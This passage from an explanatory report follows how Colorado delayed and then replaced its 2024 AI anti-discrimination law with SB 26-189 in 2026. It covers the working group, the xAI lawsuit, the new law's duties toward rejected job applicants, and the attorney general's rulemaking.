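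McCluskie's co-sponsorship of SB 4 is weaker evidence of her position than it seems, because she co-sponsored eight of the nine bills that passed in the special session besides her own two. Only nine House members signed on to SB 4 after it passed, though, and they came from both sides of the earlier dispute. They included Duran, who had voted in May to kill the bill containing the delay, as well as Lindstedt, Carter and Republican leader Pugliese.

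The House adjourned at 3:38 p.m. on McCluskie's motion. Her statement that day, in the Colorado House Democrats' *Dems Pick Up the Pieces from Trump's Big Ugly Budget Hole* (2025), covered the budget, corporate tax loopholes and health insurance premiums on the Western Slope. Neither her statement nor Rodriguez's in the same release mentioned the AI law, although he had spent most of the session negotiating over it. The release's list of accomplishments also omitted SB 4, the delay bill that had divided Democrats.

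Polis signed SB 4 on August 28. It had a petition clause, as SB 322 did after Zokaie's change in May, so it could not take effect until late November. Unless opponents forced a statewide vote, companies would have until June 30, 2026 to comply with the AI law, and lawmakers would have one more regular session to change it.

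## How the legislature replaced the law in 2026

The August vote gave lawmakers five more months before the AI law was due to take effect. Governor Polis used the time to try a different kind of negotiation, in a group he appointed. The group published a draft bill in March 2026, and in May the legislature passed a version of it, SB 26-189. The new law repealed the 2024 act about seven weeks before that act was due to start, so no company ever had to comply with the 2024 act.

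### The governor's working group

Polis appointed an 18-member group in October 2025 on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, according to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law*. Lawmakers, the governor's office and the attorney general's office took part in it, the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported. Its members included Loren Furman, the chamber's president, and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative.

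The group closed some of its meetings to the public. That may have made it easier for members to compromise, but outsiders can't tell what each side gave up or got in return.

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group released its proposal, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), on March 17. It was a complete bill that would repeal and rewrite the AI law instead of amending it. Polis praised the group's "unanimous agreement," although Consumer Finance Monitor reported that its members thought the proposal needed more work.

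The draft dropped requirements for bias audits and detailed plans to reduce risks, and relied on notices to consumers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). It also addressed the liability question that had sunk the August deal. The developer would be liable if an AI tool discriminated when a deployer used it as designed, and the deployer would be liable if it had modified the tool or used it in a way the developer didn't intend.

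If lawmakers had kept the 2024 law's original date, it would have been in effect for six weeks by March 17, so the group used the extra time the delay gave it. Titone had argued in 2025 that an early deadline would make everyone work harder, and the group might have finished sooner if the law had still been due to take effect in February.

### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court to stop him from enforcing the 2024 law against it. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The company argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also argued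 that the law was vague and burdened interstate commerce, according to a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24. Bloomberg Government reported that this was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The department argued that the law itself caused discrimination. It said deployers would have to watch for unequal results between groups, and the threat of liability would push them to adjust their systems by race or sex if they found any.

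Some ways of complying carry that risk, but a company can also reduce a disparity by dropping a hiring criterion unrelated to the job, which treats every applicant alike. The court has not ruled on any of these arguments.

Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause because lawmakers might soon replace the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, told xAI to ask later for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks a law while a case goes on. Weiser may not penalize or investigate any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the 2026 session.

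The working group's draft came out three weeks before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have shaped its contents. The lawsuit may have made lawmakers more eager to pass the draft. But the order made the June 30 deadline much less pressing, because Weiser could no longer punish anyone for breaking the law that summer.

### What SB 189 dropped and what it requires

Senators introduced SB 189 on the evening of May 1, with 12 days left in the session. The bill removed the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care, its impact assessments and its risk management programs, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). Those requirements were meant to make companies find and prevent discrimination before it harmed anyone.

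The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology," which processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output that helps someone make a decision about a person. Companies have duties only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), this means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The law does not cover spell-checkers or tools that only summarize or organize information for a human reviewer.

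Developers must give deployers documentation on a tool's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limits and how a person should review its output. Developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for at least three years.

The law is not narrower in every way, because it applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. Lawyers have described its exemptions differently. Consumer Finance Monitor wrote that the bill ended the conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, while Davis Wright Tremaine lists special treatment for insurers, health care providers, some creditors and schools. Both accounts can be true if lawmakers replaced the old exemptions with new ones, but a company can't assume its old exemption survived.

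### The rejected applicant under the new law

The woman whose résumé got a low score from the retailer's software would still have some rights under SB 189, because the software materially influences the hiring decision. Its scores determine whose résumés the recruiters read.

The retailer would have to tell her that it used such a tool, but a prominent public notice, such as a link on the application page, would be enough. It would have to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of rejecting her, and tell her how to get more information. If the tool had misread her employment dates, she could have them corrected, but she could not demand a correction of the score.

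She could also ask for a person to reconsider her application. The reviewer would need training and the authority to change the decision, and could not simply defer to the score. But the retailer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The 2024 law required human review if it was technically feasible, and a recruiter can nearly always read one more résumé. A retailer with thousands of rejected applicants could now argue that reading their résumés would cost too much.

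The biggest loss is the 2024 law's yearly assessments, which were meant to catch patterns such as a tool marking down older applicants. An applicant probably wouldn't notice such a pattern, because she sees only her own rejection, and an explanation of it might not reveal how the tool treated hundreds of others. SB 189 leaves it to applicants and the attorney general to discover the problem.

If someone did discover it, the applicant could still sue only under existing discrimination law. A court would divide liability between the software company and the retailer by their share of the fault. Neither could use a contract to shift its liability to the other, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). This could help the retailer, since a large software vendor might otherwise require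 its customers to pay for any discrimination claim.

### The votes and McCluskie's part

The Senate approved SB 189 34–1 on May 7, and the House approved it 57–6 on May 9, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, and Polis signed the bill on May 14, the day after the session ended.

The prime sponsors were Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman in the Senate, and Duran and Bacon in the House. Bill Sponsor's *Colorado Senate Bill 189* (2026) lists McCluskie as one of 39 cosponsors. Other cosponsors included Lindstedt, now a senator, who had led the push for a delay in May 2025, and Rutinel and Lieder, who had voted against the delay in August. Titone is also listed as a sponsor, as is Baisley, the Republican who had tried to repeal the 2024 law's requirements during the special session.

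McCluskie cosponsored the bill, so she almost certainly voted for it. But the Colorado General Assembly's page gives the House tally without names, and two of the 65 members voted neither yes nor no. She signed the bill on May 12, a routine formality for the speaker.

Her cosponsorship is the clearest sign that she supported any particular way of regulating AI. In August she had backed only a delay. But the bill had so many cosponsors from both sides of the earlier fights that her cosponsorship is little evidence of how hard she worked for it or whether she would have preferred a stronger one. Unlike Coleman, who held the equivalent post in the Senate, McCluskie was not a prime sponsor, but that may just be because Duran and Bacon had already sponsored AI bills.

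The session was McCluskie's last. Her closing statement, in the Colorado House Democrats' *In Ambitious Session, Democrats Focused on Affordability and Addressed Must-Fix Issues* (2026), covered housing, health care, child care and school funding. She praised lawmakers for "finding consensus across party lines" on the state's laws on defendants' competency to stand trial. The achievements she listed from her years as speaker were the school finance formula, protections for streams and wetlands, workforce opportunities and a program to lower health care costs.

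McCluskie did not mention AI in the release, though Duran and Rodriguez did. Coleman, a prime sponsor of the bill, did not mention it either, so her omission is no sign that she had doubts about the bill. In her final comments to the House, she urged members to "put partisanship aside" and stop bickering for its own sake, Wilson reports in *Colorado General Assembly adjourns 120-day legislative session*.

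### Did money doom the 2024 law?

Rodriguez attributed his original law's failure to technology companies' spending, telling a Senate committee on May 5 that they had spent so much that lawmakers could have "built us our own ballroom" at the Capitol. He said he was unhappy that the replacement was less comprehensive, and described it as having "no testing, no requirements," according to Colorado Newsline's *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026).

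A few days earlier, he had said in a written statement that the bill "strikes an appropriate balance" between consumers and businesses. His remarks to the committee are probably closer to what he thought, though a sponsor can defend the bill he is able to pass while wanting a stronger one.

Members of the working group defended the bill as a fair compromise. Fox said everyone had made concessions and warned senators that changes could upset the balance. Furman said the result proved what was possible "when you put the right people in the room." A coalition of labor and progressive groups, which included Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, was "cautiously optimistic" about the bill.

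The support of consumer and labor groups is significant because they had spent two years resisting attempts to weaken the law. But it doesn't show that they thought the new bill was as good as the original, because holding out for the original had become risky with the governor still pressing for changes.

Rodriguez was mostly right about what the bill did. The bill has requirements, but it gives the rejected applicant little that the 2024 law did not, and it removes the duties most likely to prevent her rejection. His explanation for the change is harder to accept in full. The coverage of his testimony includes no spending figures, and money doesn't explain the concerns that schools and public agencies had about their own costs. Rodriguez also blamed the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation.

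Rodriguez won one change to the working group's draft, which would have given companies up to 90 days to fix an alleged violation before the attorney general could act. He called that provision a "get-out-of-jail-free card." SB 189 allows 60 days, and that right expires in 2030. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the attorney general can also refuse it to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

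### The rules and the start date

SB 189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then on what companies have to tell people after an adverse decision. Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11, along with rules for a separate 2026 law on chatbots, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Byte Back reported that the draft also set out when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. A loose definition of either could leave someone like the rejected applicant with little more than a notice.

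Weiser's office released a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The office had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise would not bind the office later, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organizations wanted stronger rules.

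The start date had not changed by November 20, when Zweifel-Keegan wrote that companies would have to comply from January 1. Davis Polk adds that this depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time.

Enforcement will probably start later than that, because Chung's order protects companies under the new law too. Davis Wright Tremaine thought xAI had to request its injunction by June 11, 28 days after the new law's signing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket shows no request by mid-November, which suggests the parties are counting the 28 days from the adoption of the final rules. If so, and if Weiser adopts the rules on January 1, xAI will have until January 29 to file, and the court will then need time to decide. Companies will have legal duties to people like the rejected applicant from January 1, but unless the court changes the order, the attorney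 general will not be able to penalize violations from at least the first several weeks.
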